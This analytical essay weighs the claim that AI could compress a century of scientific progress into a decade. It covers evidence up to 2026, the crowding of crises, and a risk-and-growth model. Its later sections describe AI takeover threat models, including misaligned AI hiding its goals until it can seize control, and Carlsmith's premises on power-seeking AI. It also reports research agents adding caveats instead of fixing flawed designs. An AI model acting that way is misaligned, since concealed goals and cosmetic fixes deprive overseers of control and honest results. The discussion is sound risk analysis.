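Even that result is too favourable, because research effort reaches its ten million-fold level only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold each year, technological growth averages about 10.6 percent over the ten years, and the decade produces about 70 years of progress. The aggressive scenario would produce about 130 years. So if research works this way, AI effort must grow much faster than in the conservative scenario to fit a century of progress into a decade.

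By comparison, changing the numbers in the original equation makes little difference. If λ were 0.5, which would mean much more overlap between researchers, the requirement would rise from about 620-fold to about 2,900-fold, still far below ten million. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether extra researchers keep adding to progress in the way the original equation assumes. The evidence for that equation comes from a period when research effort grew about twentyfold, so it can't show what happens when effort grows ten million-fold, and neither can the evidence for any rival equation.

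### Can mathematics stand in for medicine?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that, because their claim is about average progress, fast fields such as mathematics could make up for fields slowed by experiments, such as medicine.

The tenfold speed-up is an average across fields. Suppose there were five equally important fields, and mathematics advanced 46 times as fast as it does now while the other four continued at their current speed. The average speed-up would be tenfold, but new cancer drugs and missiles would arrive no sooner.

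The average also has to measure productivity, as the equation does. A proof in pure mathematics doesn't raise productivity until someone finds a use for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also caution that when a sector becomes much more productive but people don't want much more of its output, it shrinks as a share of the economy. Agriculture was once a major employer in the United States, but after huge gains in productivity it now produces less than one percent of the country's output. A field that advances quickly may therefore count for less and less in the average.

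Progress in one field can help another. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it did in one year what would have taken 80 years of experiments. They note that AlphaFold doesn't fully explain how a protein behaves, and that researchers still need experiments to measure properties that matter in drug development. AlphaFold saves time on one step, but companies that use it still have to test their drugs on people.

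The speed of particular fields matters more for risk than the average, because the dangers MacAskill and Moorhouse list, from new bioweapons to drone swarms, come from particular technologies. Some of these could advance faster than medicine. A cyberweapon is software, and its makers don't need a regulator's approval or an eight-year trial. A drone swarm needs factories and test flights, so the speed of computer science is a weaker guide to when it will arrive. Most of these dangers could still be far off when the average reaches a century in a decade, and a few could arrive early even if the average stays well below that.

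### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That claim is stronger than MacAskill and Moorhouse's. Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Several of his arguments are still relevant to MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper.

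Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof falls on people who predict sustained, accelerating growth, because such growth is unusual and predicting it requires exceptionally good evidence. He cites a 1960 population model that fitted past growth well but predicted an infinite population by 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the burden on those who expect business as usual, arguing that current trends in AI would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for that to happen. Thorstad's objection applies less to their conservative scenario than to most such forecasts, because the scenario assumes that growth slows down. But growth would still have to continue for ten years after parity, and a trend that held before parity is only limited evidence that it would.

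Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, and that using AI researchers won't change this because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research into computer chips became about eighteen times less productive.

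The equation already includes this effect, and the chip example partly supports MacAskill and Moorhouse. Chips kept improving at the same exponential rate for four decades despite falling returns, because companies put far more people and money into the work. AI could bring another large increase in researchers. But Thorstad points out that new chip factories now cost billions of dollars and that transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and extra researchers may not solve either problem quickly.

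His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Like Karnofsky's worry about the last 1 percent, it concerns the steps that stay slow because AI can't shorten them or run them alongside others. If those steps take a tenth of the original research time, research can speed up at most tenfold, which is what the acceleration claim needs. If they take even slightly more, that kind of research can't reach a tenfold speed-up. The paper's reply about averages works only if enough important fields have fewer such steps.

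Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid part of this problem by using extra computing power to run more copies of a human-level AI researcher without making each copy more intelligent. They can do that only once such a researcher exists, so Thorstad's point is mainly a reason to think AI could take longer to reach parity with human researchers.

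### "More likely than not"

After considering experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse judge a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not". One of them was more guarded in the forum exchange, saying the paper's main point was that sustained AI progress could greatly accelerate technology and growth after parity, and calling this "plausible, though not overwhelmingly likely".

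Someone who thought the chance was 60 percent could honestly use either phrase. The phrases may also refer to different things. The paper assumes that developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down, while in the forum reply the author mentions that parity might never happen and may include that possibility in the estimate. Still, the tone differs considerably, and people who read only the paper would probably be more confident than this author was. The author also thought it unlikely that technology would be advancing ten times as fast across the board by 2030.

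## Does the evidence up to 2026 show science speeding up?

By October 2026 there was good evidence that AI capability was growing fast and that AI was doing far more of the work in AI research, but not that this research was going several times faster. The evidence was weak for a tenfold speed-up in science as a whole, and for society adopting the results quickly. Many of the most striking figures come from AI companies, and most of them measure how much work AI does rather than the pace of discovery.

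### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each AI system, they then fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

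In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

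Long tasks are expensive to test on people, so METR has few of them. Its set of 228 tasks includes 31 that take eight hours or more, and it timed people on only five of those. For Opus 4.5, the top of the likely range for the time horizon was more than 12 hours, 2.3 times the central estimate. Choices about the analysis also affect the estimates more as models reach the longest tasks in the set. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent. Neither problem is big enough to account for a fivefold rise in nine months, but together they make it hard to tell whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

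It is also unclear how well test scores predict performance on ordinary work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay from 2025, argues that scores rise quickly because AI companies treat well-known tests as training goals and pay for new training data that look almost identical to the questions. If so, a steep rise may show only that a company decided to work on that kind of question. The essay also claimed that capabilities were still improving but not accelerating. METR's shorter doubling time counts against that claim, although it is also based on test tasks.

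Progress in AI can speed up without AI doing the research. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary, reports that Anthropic found its models' scores on the index had begun to rise faster but credited human research. The summary adds that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, not what the model will contribute to the next one. Evidence about that contribution has to come from inside AI companies.

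### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the February figure at less than 1 percent. The company used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without any human. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so AI did at least large parts of it under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

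Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. Even if the figures are right, the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would take 74, making research about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead, so the speed-up could be larger. But Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

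Other figures from Anthropic sound more dramatic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a company report that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. Anthropic staff who answered a survey estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In METR's broader survey of technical workers, the estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

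Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much. Survey answers can also be inaccurate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate ones. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it.

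*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the fourfold figure to test whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If their productivity has since risen fourfold, each point has raised it by about 9 percent, below the 15 percent that the paper's model requires for self-sustaining progress. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. If the gain is only twofold, each point has raised productivity by about 4 percent.

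The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The 15 percent figure is based on the assumption, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also make, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. But the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of a tenfold gain. If that figure is used and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which the fourfold gain would pass but the twofold gain still would not. So the paper's finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining depends on two numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

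The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the paper suggests that the latest models add more per point than earlier ones did. It cites OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds the work valuable, but it doesn't show how much the work speeds up research. METR (2026) published a note on the paper by two of its authors, who write that they "can't rule out a substantial acceleration" and don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. The note doesn't necessarily represent METR's view.

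### Can AI do open-ended research?

AI could speed up AI research without speeding up the rest of science. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI requires only the narrow ones. The paper predicts that AI will advance fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics, and more slowly in messier fields.

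Mathematics fits that expectation. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI said that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a computer has confirmed a proof, mathematicians still have to judge whether the result is new or important. The manuscripts are a better sign of rapid progress than a rising test score, because the model produced research, but their number doesn't measure how many years of mathematical progress they represent.

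The evidence is much less favourable for research that a computer can't check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model differ from what it was built to handle. Neither paper was online yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments.

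The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions. They graded the agents' two papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both of which meant rejection. The agents had handled all of the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and run hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about the agents' likely performance, nine had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

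The agents failed because of poor judgement. They started with ideas much like those of the human authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers told them the research was unsound, they added caveats to their claims instead of changing the design. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

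Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models released since then might do better. Still, the grades were low enough that a little bias wouldn't change the outcome, and most of the study's material is public, so others can judge it.

The study is only limited evidence about the speed of AI research. Agents have already beaten human experts at well-defined jobs such as making a small language model train faster, and Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of AI progress consists of such jobs. If most of it does, AI research could accelerate a great deal even if agents kept writing bad papers. But the sceptical essay from Interconnects argues that the important advances come from hunches and from looking closely at data, and that optimising a score wouldn't lead anyone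 to try something like GPT-3. Its author would probably expect Kirgis and colleagues' results.

Open-ended research matters more for the acceleration claim itself. A biologist has to choose which experiment to run and recognise when an idea has failed, and the agents did both badly. If AI stays weak at these tasks, human scientists will have to keep directing the work, and the number of good ones will limit its pace.

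### More activity, smaller results

People can do much more work with AI without achieving much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Software should be one of the easier cases for AI, since a new program needs no laboratory and usually no regulator's approval.

The effects on businesses in general look smaller still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe requires productivity growth of 12.5 percent a year, or about 42 percent over three years. That is about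 thirty times what the executives expected, though they may be bad at predicting this.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the study of research agents, explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) why results might take so long. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between AI methods, such as a better way to train models; applications, the products people build with those methods; and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work to use the products. Methods can improve within months, but adoption takes much longer. Factory owners, for example, gained little from their first electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers.

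If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, making a model ten times as capable won't make a hospital or laboratory ten times as productive. The low productivity gains reported so far in the survey of executives fit their theory, but they would also fit the early years of a very rapid change, when few firms have reorganised and the best systems are only months old.

Their argument is weakest for AI companies, which don't have to wait for customers to adopt their products. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, notes that these companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. If Anthropic's figures are accurate, AI went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it within six months, which is faster than electrification ever moved. Hospitals can't adopt AI that quickly because they have to protect patients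 and satisfy regulators. Adoption may therefore be fast in AI research but slow in medicine, the main subject of Amodei's compressed century.

There is little sign of an industrial explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, which is extraordinary for a physical product. But people still build the factories and data centres, and they can also block them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects.

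### What do forecasters expect?

Experts disagree widely about what comes next. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave it 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

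Someone could accept both forecasts, because Clark predicted who could do the work and METR's forecasters predicted how fast it would go. An AI that built its successor without help might still spend months waiting for training runs. Clark also made his forecast nine months later, with more evidence available, although he has a stake in the company whose technology he was describing.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. Among respondents who expected or assumed that it would arrive before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, an AI that outperforms a top professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The forecasts don't cover how fast science would advance after that.

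### What would a tenfold speed-up look like?

In AI research, the clearest evidence would come from an experiment in which a company gave a new model to randomly chosen research teams, left the others with the old one, and compared how long the teams took to get finished results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks AI companies to run such a trial. It also asks them to publish how much computing power they use to train each model, which would let outsiders see whether algorithms were improving faster. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, research at ten times the speed would make them about 59,000 times as efficient in one year. Even research at twice the speed would make them nine times as efficient, which outsiders with good data should be able to see.

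If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, productivity growth would eventually have to rise about tenfold. National statistics would show this clearly but late, since a discovery raises productivity only after people put it to use. An earlier sign would be a sharp fall in the time slow fields take to get from an idea to a tested result. In medicine, new drugs would regularly go from the first human study to approval in about a year instead of eight. One quick approval wouldn't be enough evidence, because COVID vaccines were approved that quickly without advanced AI.

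## Why would faster progress bring many crises at once?

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't want governments to wait for proof of a tenfold speed-up before they prepare for one. New technologies raise hard questions, such as who may use a weapon or whether to ban it. A century of technology in ten years would raise a century's worth of those questions in ten years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they call the most important of these developments "grand challenges", because how people handle them strongly affects how well the future goes. The argument that the challenges would crowd together has three premises and a conclusion:

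1. New technologies bring important decisions that are hard to reverse.
2. If technology advances ten times faster, more of these decisions come up each year.
3. Human deliberation and human institutions don't speed up by as much.
4. So people make the decisions badly, or too late.

The calculation of how fast AI research effort grows gives only the size of the speed-up. If science went three times as fast instead of ten, the argument would still apply, but less strongly.

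### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent countries form within a year.

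If the events of the 20th century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different course, "filled with far more risks".

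If people also thought, talked and voted ten times as fast, they would live through the same history in less time, and nothing else would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore imagine instead that technology changes at its usual pace from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have a tenth of the time to understand nuclear weapons, argue about them and agree on rules.

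The reversed version is a better guide than the 31-hour crisis. The real crisis took 13 days partly because leaders needed time to deliberate and ships needed time to cross the Atlantic, and faster research wouldn't have shortened either. If human affairs don't speed up, a compressed century would mostly bring overlapping crises of ordinary length. People would have less time to respond only where machines set the pace, as when software carries out an attack in seconds. Some events in the thought experiment, such as thirty countries gaining independence in one year, also had little to do with research.

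### Ten challenges at a time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a century brings 20 grand challenges and each needs five years of attention. Together they need 100 years of attention, so on average one is open at any time. At ten times the speed, the same 20 challenges arrive within ten years, or two a year. If each still needs five years, an average of ten are open at once after the first five years. If AI halves the handling time, the average falls to five. To bring the average back to one, AI would have to cut the handling time to six months.

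The number of challenges open at once can also rise well above the average. If challenges arrive at random, four or more are open about 2 percent of the time at the normal pace and about 99 percent of the time at ten times that pace. If AI halves the time needed to handle each challenge, the figure at the faster pace falls to about 73 percent.

The problem is worse if the same few people have to deal with every challenge. A government that could handle only one at a time would finish two of the 20 during the decade. Simultaneous challenges can also interfere with each other, and ten challenges make 45 possible pairs. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that combining all AGI development in one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but could also give a few people too much power.

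### Which challenges can wait?

A natural reply is that people need to solve only misalignment. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the other challenges won't matter. If it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, it can solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right for some problems but wrong for most of the challenges they list:

| Grand challenge | Example | Why people can't leave it to superintelligence |
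|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI hides its goals until it can seize control | It may come first |
| Highly destructive technologies | Someone builds a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth | They may come first |
| Concentration of power | A ruler controls an AI army that never disobeys | It may come first, and chances to prevent it may end early |
| Value lock-in | A regime uses loyal AI to make its values permanent | Chances to prevent it may end early |
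| Digital minds | Society must decide what rights AI systems have without knowing whether they are conscious | Chances to set good rules may end early |
| Space governance | The first country to reach resources beyond Earth keeps them | Chances to set good rules may end early |
| Competitive pressures | Countries that take shortcuts on safety overtake those that don't | Chances to restrain them may end early |
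| Damage to public reasoning | AI produces persuasive arguments for falsehoods | It may come first |

Another challenge they list is making sure that people share in the new wealth, and they expect others that nobody has imagined.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late. Searching by hand for new drugs also makes less sense if AI will soon do it far better. But a group might be able to seize a country with AI well short of superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from powerful people. If the group succeeded, it would also control the later superintelligence that everyone else was hoping would restore the balance of power.

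Other chances to act may end before superintelligence can help. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. These could last for decades, as the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Replacing the head of a government or company can take years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends.

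Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. For example, the United States and China could agree that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of having all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign such an agreement. It would also have little reason to keep one it had already signed, so the bargain works only if something can enforce it against the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

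Leaving some challenges for later would still reduce the number open at once. If eight of the 20 challenges in the illustration could wait, an average of six would be open at a time instead of ten. People could also postpone a challenge deliberately. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send space-settling probes beyond the solar system, which would leave time to ask superintelligence how best to govern the settlement of other stars.

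### Would decisions speed up too?

The argument depends heavily on human institutions staying slow. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US drug regulator, which held its key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. One possible reason is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. More intelligence wouldn't have shortened that notice period. But regulators approved the COVID vaccines far faster than most drugs, so the case is also evidence that institutions can speed up in an emergency.

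AI could also help people decide faster. It could check claims, forecast the effects of a policy, and find deals that human negotiators miss. Both sides could give an AI negotiator their secrets, and it could propose an agreement and then erase them. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They expect AI to improve public reasoning on balance, even though it will also make persuasive falsehoods easier to produce.

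How much this would help depends on which part of the work is slow. Suppose research and drafting take four of the five years each challenge needs, and AI does them instantly. If people still need a year to argue, vote and learn to trust each other, two challenges would be open at a time instead of ten. Leaders would also have to use the help. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants in sensitive jobs often can't easily use the best AI models, and that officials already choose advisers partly for their loyalty.

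Slow adoption of new technology might also keep the crises from arriving all at once. A discovery often raises a political question only after someone builds something with it and other people start using it. Huge nuclear arsenals, for example, need factories as well as designs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process of building and adoption to take decades.

But slow adoption gives less protection against dangers that need only one user, since a single laboratory could release an engineered germ. The defences that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend include germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors and stocks of protective equipment, which must reach many buildings and people. Slow adoption could therefore delay these defences longer than it delays an attack.

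### Risk per year and total risk

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, but they explicitly say they are not arguing that fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. These views are compatible because faster progress would also shorten the dangerous period.

Suppose the next century of technology carries a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year. At the normal pace, the chance of catastrophe over the century is about 18 percent. If the same technology arrives in ten years and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance falls to 2 percent. If people face ten times as many dangers at once and the yearly risk rises tenfold, the chance is about 18 percent again. If the yearly risk rises twentyfold, the chance is about a third. Overlap therefore increases the total risk only if it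 makes people handle each danger worse than they would if they faced that danger by itself.

People alive today might still prefer slower progress even if the total risk were the same, because over the next ten years they would face a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at the normal pace and the full 18 percent at the faster pace.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, use a mathematical model to argue that faster progress usually lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe. They define such a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, and call its probability per unit of time the hazard rate. In the simplest version of their model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X),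 where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time.

If technology moves twice as fast through a dangerous range, people spend half as long there, and that range adds half as much to the total risk. The hazard rate may rise sooner, so people living through the acceleration can believe it is making them less safe even while the total falls. If progress stops, the hazard rate stays flat but the total keeps growing. A world stuck at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

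This only helps if technology eventually makes the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second mechanism is one reason it might. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* (Works in Progress) that poor people have to concentrate on making a living, while richer people care more about the environment and about risks to life. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that standard economic models predict this shift towards safety and that it seems consistent with the data.

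In the model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up:

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α represents how much danger technology adds, and β how much society can reduce the danger by consuming less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β is larger than α. Otherwise, society could not lower the risk even by spending every gain from new technology on safety.

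The outcome also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At 1.5, the value they use, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of a little more to about 35 percent of what it was. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate rises and then falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that income inequality rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

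In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines slowly, giving about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. An extra 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe from the haste itself would cancel the gain.

### When the model supports the crowding argument

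The result requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, while technology keeps adding danger and can be sped up. If technology grows slowly enough, safety stays ahead and the total risk over time is finite. If technology speeds up too much, that total grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. Laws and treaties that take as long as ever to make would resemble the safety measures in this example, so it supports the crowding argument.

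Danger may also come from introducing a technology rather than from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with another exponent, ζ, which measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to the speed of progress. If ζ is 1 and safety policy doesn't change, introducing ten technologies together is as risky as introducing them one after another. If ζ is 0.7, going ten times as fast halves the cumulative risk, and if ζ is 1.3, it doubles it. For this kind of danger, the crowding argument amounts to the claim that ζ is greater than 1, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave its value open.

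They also find that a good safety policy can make a brief acceleration reduce risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This result depends on safety measures that protect against several dangers at the same cost as one. Testing wastewater for new viruses is such a measure, because the same tests work however many risky experiments are under way, but protective equipment is not, because each laboratory needs its own. The attention of a head of government is more like protective equipment, since an hour spent on one crisis isn't available for another. Simultaneous dangers are therefore cheaper to handle in the model but harder to handle in the crowding argument, and which is right probably depends on the danger.

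The model's planner also weighs safety against consumption sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think slowing technology would reduce the total risk only if policy failed badly enough and long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft, Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect such a failure. Countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear a rival will conquer them, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. This objection applies especially to AI, because companies and governments already compete to be first.

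In another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a commenter raised a different problem, that if the world is fairly safe now but has to pass through a very dangerous period to reach lasting safety, it might be better not to start. If existing technology is already dangerous, standing still only postpones the catastrophe, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that complete stagnation is the safest path if only new technology is dangerous.

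In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That is an argument against stopping technological progress altogether, but it doesn't show that a century of progress in a decade would be safe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting an intelligence explosion sooner as one of the ways to slow its fastest part. If developers improved AI software faster now, less room for improvement would be left when AI took over the research, so the jump at that point would be smaller. People would have longer to react and could use good AI advice before they faced the hardest decisions.

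## Does the AI takeover argument depend on rapid scientific progress?

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI takeover as one of many challenges that would arrive close together if technology sped up. Most people who fear takeover worry instead about misalignment in AI much more capable than people, and that risk might not depend on how fast fields like cancer research advance. Someone who doubts the acceleration claim therefore can't dismiss takeover without checking which steps of the argument rely on that claim.

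One way to test whether the takeover argument depends on rapid scientific progress is to assume that science keeps its present speed and see which premises fail. The assumption is hypothetical, since AI that could defeat humanity would presumably be good at science too, and anyone who expects such AI will probably expect some acceleration. But eight-year drug trials, for example, could keep science slow without preventing a takeover.

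The test has two versions because AI research could speed up without the rest of science speeding up. The mild version holds science outside AI at its present speed, and the strict version also holds AI research at its present speed. AI can still improve under the strict version. METR's time horizons for AI models rose about fivefold in nine months of 2025, when people still directed the research.

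### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the takeover argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | If science keeps its present speed |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | Still possible, perhaps later |
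| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | Slightly weaker incentives |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | More time to find a solution |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | More time to catch early cases |
| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | Less likely |
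| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No change |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Both figures are one person's rough guesses from several years ago, and he called the original estimate "highly-unstable". The premises are more useful than the numbers for this question, and none of them is about faster scientific progress. The first includes scientific research only as one example of a task that brings power, alongside strategy, engineering and persuasion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's premises into claims about timing, awareness, misalignment and power-seeking, which don't require faster science either.

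Carlsmith also argues that, contrary to a common belief, serious takeover risk can arise without a dramatic leap in AI. In his view, the risk doesn't require capability to rise very fast, break with past trends, end up concentrated in one group, or grow explosively because AI improves AI, though any of these could make a difference.

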